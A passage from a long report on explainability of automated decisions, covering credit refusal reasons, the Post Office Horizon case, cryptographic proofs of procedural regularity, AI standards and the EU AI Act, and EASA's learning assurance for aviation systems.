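|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 76 | none | 100 | 20 |
| Card debt | −20 | −16 | 4 | −14 | 6 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −8 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 72 | | 100 | |

The applicant's main problem is length of residence if the lender compares them with people who narrowly passed, but income if it compares them with all applicants. In the first comparison, income is not a problem at all. The lender may use either method, so it can lawfully give different principal reasons for the same refusal.

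Both methods also work only if each factor has its own points. A neural network that combines factors in complicated ways doesn't assign points to individual factors, so a lender using one needs a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution. The notice can be only as accurate as those estimates.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to have guidance on this problem. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender cannot justify breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders may not rely on a checklist of sample reasons if those reasons do not accurately reflect the decision.

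The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice does not dispute the content of any of the 67 documents it withdrew. The regulation still requires specific reasons, and the official interpretation still requires accurate ones. But the Bureau announced that it would reduce enforcement to what the law requires, so lenders may feel less pressure to comply.

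A reason is also less useful when the law offers fewer grounds for challenging it. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in force since July 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation. That test let people challenge a lending practice for its unequal effects on a protected group, even if unintended. An applicant can still learn that length of residence counted, but can no longer use this test to argue that the factor is discriminatory.

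Rights also vary with the source of the data and the applicant's state. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that an applicant refused because of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. Seeing the data could be more useful than an explanation of the model to an applicant with someone else's missed payment on file. But a file may contain hundreds of entries, and an explanation would show which ones are worth checking.

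### Horizon and the limits of written code

People can be just as unable to challenge software that programmers wrote line by line. From 1999, UK Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Many paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

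Some of the shortfalls did not exist. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, the screen appeared to freeze while a worker was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The worker pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

A list of the four identical entries behind that shortfall would have shown that something was wrong, without anyone having to understand the whole program. But sub-postmasters often could not get the records they needed to investigate a shortfall, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having such problems.

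The law made it harder to challenge computer evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on such evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed this requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability but failed to investigate and disclose them properly. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

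People affected by conventional software therefore need reasons too. Horizon's code was readable in principle, but this did not help defendants who had no access to the code, the error records or an expert. Once the courts obtained Horizon's records, experts could trace particular shortfalls to particular bugs. With a neural network, experts might still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant, even if a court obtained all its weights.

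### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

People affected by a decision can have some protection without any explanation of the rule behind it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system to account. The paper instead proposes guaranteeing procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixes its rule in advance and applies it to everyone, so the organisation cannot design the rule to disadvantage a particular person.

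The method begins with a cryptographic commitment. Before considering any applications, the lender calculates a short code from its scoring rule and a secret random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and if the lender later substitutes a different rule, that rule will not match the code.

For each decision, the lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, produces this result. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The applicant in the loan example could verify, without learning any of the weights, that the rule produces a refusal for an income of $40,000, a debt of $5,000, two years of residence and one missed payment. If an employee had secretly used a harsher rule for people with foreign surnames, the proof would fail.

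This method could also address the Vienna court's worry that a company might describe one calculation and use another. It particularly suits lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. Someone who loses a fair lottery can get no better reason than the random draw, but they can ask for proof that the draw was fair.

Procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A lender could commit to a racist rule, apply it to everyone, and prove that it had done so. Kroll and colleagues therefore want oversight bodies to be able to check that the committed rule has the properties the law requires. In the Horizon case, commitments to the transaction records could have exposed later changes to them, but a proof that the program had run as written would have confirmed the false £24,000 shortfall. A rejected loan applicant also could not learn from such a proof how to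 get a loan next time. For a large neural network, producing the proof can take far more computing than making the decision.

### Rationalisation and gaming

Critics object that an organisation can use explanations to make a bad decision look reasonable. A lender might refuse someone because of their postcode and then cite their debt. The laws in Europe and the United States forbid this by requiring lenders to give the actual reasons, but a refused applicant cannot check whether the lender has complied. A regulator with access to the model can test the explanation by reducing the debt in the application and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal however small the debt is, debt was not the whole reason.

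An explanation that gives only carefully selected true reasons is harder to detect. The lender in the example could mention only income, which gives the applicant nothing to dispute, and leave out the missed payment, which might have been recorded in error. The US interpretation forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason, but the choice of comparison group affects which reasons count as principal. Access to the underlying data gives applicants some protection, because they can find errors that the lender's explanation leaves out.

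Another objection is that people who know a rule can game it. The applicant could borrow $2,500 from a relative, pay off half the card debt the day before applying, and reach 70 points while owing as much as before. If many people did this, card debt would become a worse predictor of default, and the lender would either lose money or refuse more people who would have repaid.

The risk of gaming depends on the factor. An applicant who pays off the debt from savings also gains ten points by responding to the rule, but does owe less. Gaming works when an input is easier to change than what it is supposed to measure. The lender can reduce gaming by asking about all debts. Keeping the rule secret does not stop people who can pay a well-informed adviser from gaming it, so secrecy may disadvantage honest applicants most.

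Explanations can reveal more of a rule than they appear to. In the loan example, a letter listing all four changes that would each have led to approval would show that $5,000 of income, $2,500 of debt, two years of residence and one missed payment are worth the same number of points. Someone who also knew the applicant's details could then work out the lender's decision for anyone else. A letter listing only one change would reveal much less, but it would give the applicant fewer options.

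Secrecy is easier to defend where people have a strong incentive to deceive the system and little legitimate need to adapt to it, as in fraud detection. The AI Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit assessment, and Article 86 allows other laws to restrict the right to an explanation. An organization that keeps its rule secret could still protect the people affected from arbitrary treatment by committing to the rule and having a court or regulator check that commitment.

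## Standards and laws that make explainability part of trustworthiness

Laws on credit decisions treat an explanation as a service to the applicant, so a lender has to show that applicants received reasons they could use. Standards for trustworthy AI may also treat explainability as a property that a system should have, like accuracy, or as evidence that helps people judge the system. A supplier that offers explanations as evidence has to show that the explanations would reveal a fault if the system had one.

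Most of the standards are voluntary, although a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract. The EU's AI Act is law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any industry. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

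- validity and reliability, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safety
- security, and resilience when something unexpected happens
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it as the base for the other characteristics. A runway alarm that misses small children therefore fails this condition, even if its rule is perfectly readable and its makers can explain it well.

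It is less clear whether an accurate system can be trustworthy without being explainable. NIST accepts that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that organisations may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. Yet it also calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". One hospital could accept an AI breast-screening system because of the Swedish trial, even without an account of the network's reasoning, while another could reject the same system because explainability is its weakest characteristic. NIST wants such choices to be open and justifiable, but provides no rule for making them.

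NIST lists explainability as a property of trustworthy AI, but values it mostly as a way to get evidence about a system. Explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. NIST also points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, especially as the system changes. This is a good argument for explanations where testing is weak, but not where a trial has already measured the results that matter.

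NIST also makes a more doubtful assumption, that people perceive risks because they cannot make sense of a system's output. If so, an explanation might reduce the perceived risk without changing the real risk. For example, fluent justifications could reassure a judge who trusts a racist scoring system.

NIST also defines its terms differently from ISO/IEC, which uses explainability and interpretability as synonyms. In NIST's scheme, transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system made a decision, and interpretability covers why, including what the output means to the user. For the applicant who scored 60, the scoring formula would explain how the lender's system reached its decision. Telling the applicant that 60 is ten points short of approval would help with interpretability. A supplier that calls its system "interpretable" may therefore be promising different things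 under the two schemes.

### The unfinished revision

In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation, and in August its website still described the new version as in progress. The instruction could affect the text on fairness, but it does not mention explainability.

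NIST has renamed its web page on AI to *Super intelligence*. The page, last modified on 30 September 2026, keeps its original 2017 publication date and still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework, open for comment until 6 October, to help organisations design their own evaluations of AI systems instead of all using the same tests. If NIST adopts this approach, two suppliers of similar systems may publish results that buyers cannot compare directly.

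### Four principles for systems that need explanations

NIST's earlier report on explainable AI calls for explainability in fewer cases than the framework does. Phillips and colleagues recognise that some AI systems may not need explanations, and their four principles apply only to systems that are meant or required to be explainable. The report is research and has no legal force. It presents the principles as a guide to future work on measurement.

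The first principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons. It does not require them to be correct, informative or even intelligible, because separate principles cover understanding and accuracy. A buyer who asks only whether a runway detector "provides explanations" could therefore be told yes even if all its explanations are false.

Making an explanation easier to understand can also make it less accurate. An air traffic controller might have no use for a full account of a network's calculations, but a one-sentence summary might leave out an important interaction. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the required level of detail to vary with the audience.

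Their opening example shows how easily people confuse trust with evidence. One researcher's father, who had cancer, trusted his treatment because his oncologist explained it well. The explanation was valuable because it made him feel like a partner with some control. But it was not evidence that the treatment worked, since the surgeons who preferred radical mastectomy could have explained their operation just as well.

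### Trustworthiness that people can verify

The technical report TR 24028 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. The report provides information but sets no requirements.

The definition makes evidence part of trustworthiness. Suppose an airport expects its detector to recognise people in any clothing. The detector may already do this, but if every test image shows a bright jacket, nobody has verified it. An explanation could help verify it, as could a test with people in dark coats, and neither has priority under the definition.

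The ISO/IEC report gives twelve examples of characteristics that contribute to trustworthiness, including reliability, safety, accountability and transparency. Explainability is not among them, though the list is not meant to be complete. Elsewhere, the report describes explainability as an approach to establishing trust and, alongside controllability and testing, as a measure that can reduce a system's weaknesses. It treats explainability mainly as a means of achieving or checking other qualities.

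TR 24028 also notes that members of the public may base their trust on a "subjective pedagogical explanation" of a system's behaviour instead of objective verification. By ISO/IEC's definition, however, such an explanation does not make the system trustworthy. The report also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so nobody can use it to certify that a system is trustworthy enough.

### From improving trustworthiness to evaluating it

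The specification TS 6254 deals entirely with explainability, and the description of its purpose changed during drafting. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, a page last updated in July 2024, the overarching goal of explainability is to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems. A draft from March 2025 uses "evaluate" instead, and ISO/IEC (2025) kept that word in the version published in September 2025. The earlier description also refers to users deciding how much to "trust" a system, which the published version changes to "rely on".

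An explanation that reveals a fault does not improve the system until someone repairs the fault. Until then, the explanation should make people rely on the system less, which counts as a success if the goal is to evaluate the system.

Publicity for the specification did not keep this distinction. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), the announcement from the UK's national standards body, calls transparency throughout a system's life the best way to build trust among users and developers. Atf and Lewis found a low correlation between explainability and trust, so the evidence for that claim is weak, and greater trust is not always deserved.

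ISO/IEC covers ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and data providers to auditors, regulators and the people a system assesses. One person can also need different explanations at different times. A judge might first have to decide whether to use a bail risk tool at all, which requires evidence about the whole tool. When the judge later decides how far to rely on its score for one defendant, it would help to know whether the tool handles similar cases reliably.

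The guidance covers eight stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. Starting at inception makes sense because some choices are hard to reverse. A team that learns just before deployment that it needs explanations may have only post-hoc methods left, when it could have chosen a readable model at the outset and built its whole review around reading it.

An annex to the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 divides concerns and limitations into human cognitive biases (such as confirmation bias and over-interpretation), excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication problems such as information overload. These categories fit the experiments in which explanations persuaded users to accept wrong answers. But the annex is informative, so it only warns developers about such effects and does not require them to measure whether their own explanations cause them.

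TS 6254 is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC hopes it will help organisations comply with regulations that require explainability, transparency or interpretability, but following it does not prove compliance with any particular law.

### The quality model for ordinary software and the one for AI

Standards for ordinary software have a longer history. ISO/IEC 25010 divides software product quality into characteristics such as reliability, security and maintainability, each with several sub-characteristics. Customers and suppliers can use the list to check whether their requirements are complete. TR 24028 notes that the series containing ISO/IEC 25010 was written for software that processes data using "explicit logic".

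ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, adapts this model to AI. The biggest change concerns correctness. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software quality website, quotes the standard's reason: AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Engineers expect some wrong results from a learned system and have to measure how often they occur, whereas a wrong result from an ordinary program is normally a defect to repair.

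| | Ordinary software (25010) | AI systems (25059) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the program should give correct results | some wrong results are expected, so measure both right and wrong ones |
| Finding the cause of a fault | analysability, a part of maintainability | carried over from 25010 |
| Informing people about the system | no separate heading for transparency | transparency, both in the product and in use |
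| Human control | general ease of operation | adds user controllability and intervenability |

Neither model has a heading for explainability. The closest heading in the ordinary model is analysability, which includes how easily engineers can diagnose the causes of a failure. Diagnosis depends mostly on clear structure and good records when the system is written code, but for a neural network it may depend on whether anyone has a faithful explanation, which makes the same requirement much harder to meet. The AI model's transparency heading does not replace explainability, because a supplier can communicate a great deal about a system without being able to explain its outputs.

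In August 2024 the European standards body CEN adopted the quality model for AI systems unchanged (ISO/IEC, 2024). National standards bodies in CEN's member countries must adopt it too, but companies need not follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Voting on a draft second edition closed in March 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft adds traceability for AI services and environmental sustainability for products, but still has no heading for explainability.

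The draft's introduction agrees that conventional software standards do not deal adequately with systems that are unpredictable and depend on data. It proposes modifying existing verification and validation methods and writing new standards for testing AI, so it treats better tests as the first response to the loss of readable logic.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on one, from the deployer, which uses the system. If a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

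Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

The phrase "where applicable" in Article 13 leaves room for argument. Suppose the bank learns from the instructions that 80% of past applicants with a score of 70 repaid their loans. The bank can then interpret a score of 70 in one sense, because it knows what the score predicts, but it still does not know why a particular applicant scored 60. A provider could argue that Article 13 requires only the first kind of information, while a regulator could reply that the bank needs the second kind to use the score appropriately. The bank may need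 reasons anyway, because Article 86 gives some of the people affected a separate right to an explanation.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act mentions interpretation tools as an aid to understanding outputs, but the experiments on reliance suggest that such a tool could increase automation bias if it makes every answer look convincing. A provider that adds heatmaps to meet the requirement on interpretation should therefore check that they do not make overseers less alert to this bias.

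Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It covers faults, feedback loops and attacks that use altered inputs or training data, but it does not mention explanations. The Act covers performance and understanding in separate articles, and a provider has to satisfy both, so it cannot use good test results to make up for output that deployers cannot interpret, or a clear explanation to make up for inaccuracy.

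These three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

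Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the articles lack. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Adoption by CEN alone does not have this effect. CEN and its partner body CENELEC have been preparing a standard for the Act, prEN 18229. One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers accuracy and robustness. Delays to such standards were a main reason for postponing the rules.

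### IEEE's levels and the OECD's principle

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A system meets a level for users if it provides a particular feature. At level 1, users get written information about how the system should behave. At level 3, they can ask for an immediate explanation of what it has just done, and at level 4, they can ask for one of what it would do in a given situation.

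An assessor can fairly easily check whether a robot answers when someone asks why it stopped, but checking whether the answer is true is much harder. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. However, the levels mainly record which features exist, so a detector could reach level 3 with a program that only describes the picture.

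The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are recommendations to governments and AI developers and have no legal force. One principle covers transparency and explainability, and another covers robustness, security and safety. Under the first, explanation is mainly for the people a system affects. Where feasible and useful, they should receive plain information about the factors or logic behind its output, and those it harms should be able to challenge that output.

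| Document | Legal force | Main role of explainability | What an explanation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | voluntary | property, justified mostly by its value as evidence | the organisation decides |
| NISTIR 8312 (four principles) | none (research report) | property of systems that need to explain themselves | be understandable and accurate, with no set score |
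| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | none (informative report) | evidence, and a way to reduce weaknesses | no set level |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | voluntary guidance | evidence, and a service to some stakeholders | depends on the stakeholder's objective |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | voluntary | no heading; transparency is a property | not covered separately |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | service to deployers and overseers | let them interpret the output, with no set score |
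| IEEE 7001 | voluntary | property, with levels for each audience | provide the features of the chosen level |
| OECD principles | recommendation | service to people affected | help them understand and challenge the output |

### A pass mark for explanations

Most of these documents give an assessor little support for rejecting a bad explanation. Suppose two firms sell runway detectors. One supplies explanations that correctly predict how its detector responds when a jacket is removed, and the other supplies fluent descriptions of the picture. Both could say that they had addressed explainability under NIST's framework. DO-178C is much stricter about tests. It requires engineers to close or justify any gap in MC/DC left by the tests for a Level A program.

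NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds for all seven characteristics, not just explainability, to human judgement, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy. But accuracy has well-established measures, so an airport can set its own limit on how many people a system misses and ask a laboratory to check whether the system meets it. When Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021, researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues have since proved that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

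A single number could also be meaningless. The attribution for detector f, which misses a person in a dark coat, had an infidelity of about 67. If the engineers divided all the detector's scores and its alarm threshold by ten, every alarm would stay the same, but the infidelity would fall to about 0.67. The explanation would then meet a standard that required a value below 1, which it had previously failed.

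An engineer, a controller and a loan applicant need different explanations. Defenders of the present standards argue that these needs vary too much for a common pass mark, but this variation does not rule out testing whether each explanation meets its audience's needs.

An engineer needs explanations that reveal faults. Testers could plant shortcuts in 60 detectors and count how many an explanation method exposes. If it exposes all 60, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% (3/60) of similar faults. Testers would also have to run the method on detectors without faults, because a method that flagged every detector would also catch every fault.

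An explanation given to a controller should help the controller make fewer mistakes, so the one in the earlier example, which lowered the controllers' accuracy, would fail. A regulator could test an explanation given to a loan applicant by entering the change that the lender suggested and running the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the explanation was false.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and suppliers could design their systems to pass such tests, just as Slack and colleagues built models to fool LIME and SHAP. But a standard could require disclosure without setting the same threshold for everyone. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, so buyers can compare systems and regulators can check the claims. A standard for Article 13 could likewise require providers to state who an explanation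 is for, what decision it should help with, how they tested it and how often it misled people.

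## Aviation rules that combine learning assurance with explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most standards bodies in specifying who needs an explanation and what it should achieve. EASA already had demanding rules for software written by programmers, including DO-178C. For learned systems, it proposed adding learning assurance, a process for showing that the learning has worked, and a set of objectives for explainability.

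EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, gives guidance on learning assurance and explainability for machine-learning systems that assist people or work under their supervision. Companies can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

When training determines a system's behaviour, engineers cannot refine its requirements into code, so EASA directs much of the checking to the data and the training. Learning assurance is the planned work of showing, with enough confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data, and stay reliable when conditions vary.

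Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, added a second V to make a W. For the runway detector, the steps would be as follows:

1. Engineers derive the detector's requirements from those of the aircraft. They define its operating conditions, such as ranges of brightness and camera blur, and set requirements for the quality of the data.
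2. They collect and label images, then divide them into separate sets for training, for comparing models during training, and for the final test.
3. Before training, they choose the types of network to try, the measures of success and the method for selecting a model.
4. They train networks, compare them, and select the best one.
5. They run the selected network on the test images. The results show how well it should perform on new images and how it fails, which the safety assessment has to take into account.
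6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps removing parts of it to save computing power.
7. They check that the converted network is still accurate enough and that it runs within its time and memory limits.
8. They independently check that the data were complete and representative, and that the team used them correctly throughout.
9. They test the detector, and then the system around it, against the original requirements.

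The first V ends with the test of the trained network in step 5, and the second begins with its conversion in step 6. In practice, engineers repeat many of the steps.

The test result is valid only if the test images are kept out of training and selection. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors that each fail on 1% of images, with unrelated errors. On 1,000 test images, each should make about ten errors, but the luckiest of the 20 will probably make five or fewer. If the team used those images to choose that detector, it would report a failure rate of 0.5% or less, when the true rate is 1%.

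### Learning assurance as an explanation

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) argue that learning assurance itself explains a system. The study came from a second EASA and Daedalean project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined a camera system for detecting other aircraft. Daedalean was developing this system as a product, so it had an interest in finding a workable route to approval.

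A network performs too many calculations for people to follow, so Cima and colleagues propose an explanation based instead on the data, the W-shaped process, and the mathematics that links performance on test data to performance on new data. A pilot can judge whether the images in the data represent real flying, and a machine-learning specialist can check the mathematics.

Cima and colleagues consider this explanation stronger than any available for complex human decisions. Nobody can fully explain how a pilot's brain recognises an aircraft, so people base their trust in pilots on training and on long experience showing that humans usually cope with unfamiliar situations.

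The learning assurance argument explains why engineers should expect the detector to perform well, but not why the detector produces a particular output. The two sealed runway detectors, one of which responded to people and the other to jackets, could have gone through the same process with the same images, and the argument would then be identical for both. It is therefore evidence of reliability, and it explains behaviour only in a loose sense.

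Correct data and learning assurance give a mathematical limit on how often the system is likely to fail, although Cima and colleagues also describe them as "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". Like the 3/n rule, this limit holds only if the test images and the images in service are independent samples from the same operating conditions.

### Using explanations to check the data

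According to Cima and colleagues, explanation methods can help engineers find out whether the data match the operating conditions. The methods "do not add missing hypotheses to learning assurance", because the assurance argument already assumes this match.

One of their examples is a well-known story, probably folklore, about a tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day. Suppose photographers took every picture of a tank in the morning and every picture of an empty field in the afternoon. Sorting the pictures by time of day and by whether they showed a tank would leave two of the four groups empty. The data would fail their requirements, and engineers could discover this without explaining the model.

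But engineers can make this check only if they have thought to consider time of day. The runway team might record the light, weather and distance for every image but not what people are wearing. If an explanation highlighted a jacket, they could realize that clothing belongs on the list. The explanation adds no new assumption to the mathematics, but it can help engineers notice a condition that nobody had considered.

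Cima and colleagues compare using explanation methods to running a statistical test. Engineers start by assuming that the model uses the data in a way that does not match its operating conditions, then look for enough evidence to reject that assumption. In statistics, people commonly reject an assumption if the observed result would occur less than 5% of the time when the assumption is true.

Explanations would rarely meet this standard on their own. If a method catches 60% of shortcuts, a faulty detector will get a clean result 40% of the time. Three independent checks would all come out clean 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and four would 2.6% of the time, so the engineers would need four checks. If each check catches only 15% of shortcuts, they would need 19. They would need even more if the checks tend to miss the same faults.

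### A traffic cone mistaken for a helicopter

In a demonstration at Daedalean, a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The network had learned from images of R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a triangular part shaped much like a cone. Cima and colleagues cite this as an example of the unwanted associations that explanation methods can identify.

However, the error was visible in the network's output, so nobody needed an explanation to notice it. Elsewhere, Cima and colleagues claim more modestly that explanation methods could have helped engineers understand why the network consistently made this mistake. For example, engineers could look for training images that produce similar activity inside the network. If these mostly show R66 helicopters, the shape of the rotor support becomes a plausible cause.

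Finding the cause would help engineers choose a repair. They could add pictures of traffic cones to the training data, but the network might still react to other triangular objects. More seriously, the network might miss a helicopter whose rotor support was hidden. Engineers could test for both problems with new pictures, but without a suspected cause they might never think to test for the missed helicopter.

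Missing an aircraft is usually more dangerous than raising a false alarm, and harder to explain. When the system detects an aircraft, it can show the pilot an enlarged part of the image. The pilot can then check the detection without knowing how the network made it, much as people in the maze experiment could check a highlighted path. Cima and colleagues point out that a clear justification is harder to give when the system detects nothing, because no single part of the image can show that the sky is empty.

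They also warn that engineers who apply explanation methods without clear requirements may gain false confidence. For instance, engineers can draw the filters in a network's first layer, which are small patterns that the network compares with each part of an image. Noisy filters may indicate too little training, but clean ones do not show that training succeeded. Researchers who generate images to show what activates a network also tend to publish the ones easiest to interpret.

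Cima and colleagues therefore recommend setting requirements before choosing a method. A saliency map should pass the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The program that draws the map should not have access to the correct answer. On known images, the map should highlight the aircraft and little else.

These requirements can rule out bad methods, but they do not prove that a particular explanation is right. The 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues, from the French-Canadian research project DEEL, identifies the lack of methods for proving explanations correct as an open problem. This matters much more when a company submits an explanation as evidence that its detector recognises people for the right reasons than when engineers use one to look for faults, because the engineers can confirm a suspected fault by experiment.

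### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, and recognises that the W-shaped learning assurance process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. But it requires learning assurance first, because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the system's performance.

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need detailed information and usually have time to study it. It should help them connect inputs to outputs, find remaining bias, and show that the system has no unintended behaviour. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They need less detail but may need an explanation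 within seconds.

Development explainability applies to every system, but the need for operational explainability depends on what the system does. A display that points out nearby aircraft requires nothing beyond existing design rules. An assistant that recommends a diversion route should explain its advice, because the crew has to decide whether to follow it. A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot needs to explain itself well enough for the two to negotiate. A fully autonomous aircraft needs no operational explanations, because it has no user to read them. All the evidence for the systems with the most authority has to come from work done before and after the flight.

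Issue 02 contains 19 explainability objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Identify who needs explanations apart from end users, what they need, and which methods can provide it |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-08 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record the results |
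| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after a flight |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | Decide which outputs need explaining to users, and make the explanations clear and useful for judging a decision |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Choose a suitable level of detail, and let users adjust it if the system has settings for this |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Provide explanations at the right time, with more detail on request |
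| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Prepare users to respond to the monitoring results, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions |

Eight of these objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09, EXP-18 and EXP-19) concern confidence levels, monitoring or records. A company could meet them without giving a reason for any output. For example, a warning that an image is too dark gives a controller reason to be careful with the detector but doesn't explain what triggered its alarm. These objectives may still be among the most useful. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, confidence scores helped people about as much as explanations did.

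The recordings also make later explanations possible. EASA wants them detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If investigators have the original images and the same version of the network, they can change one feature at a time and see whether the output changes.

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In one EASA example, a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, and the crew should know before it does so because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation might be useful only afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent" explainability, since they can use that knowledge to interpret the system's actions without receiving a message.

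EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for EXP-17, which requires explanations to be valid. A company could therefore have detailed guidance on presenting an explanation but none on showing that it is true. Delseny and colleagues found that methods were lacking in this same area.

The other weakness is in EXP-13, where EASA advises companies to consider users' trust when deciding how much detail to give. Users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while others may want more information before they accept its decision. But users who trust the system too much may need the most help noticing its errors. EXP-12 sets the better goal of helping users judge whether a decision is appropriate.

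### Limits on the use of opaque models

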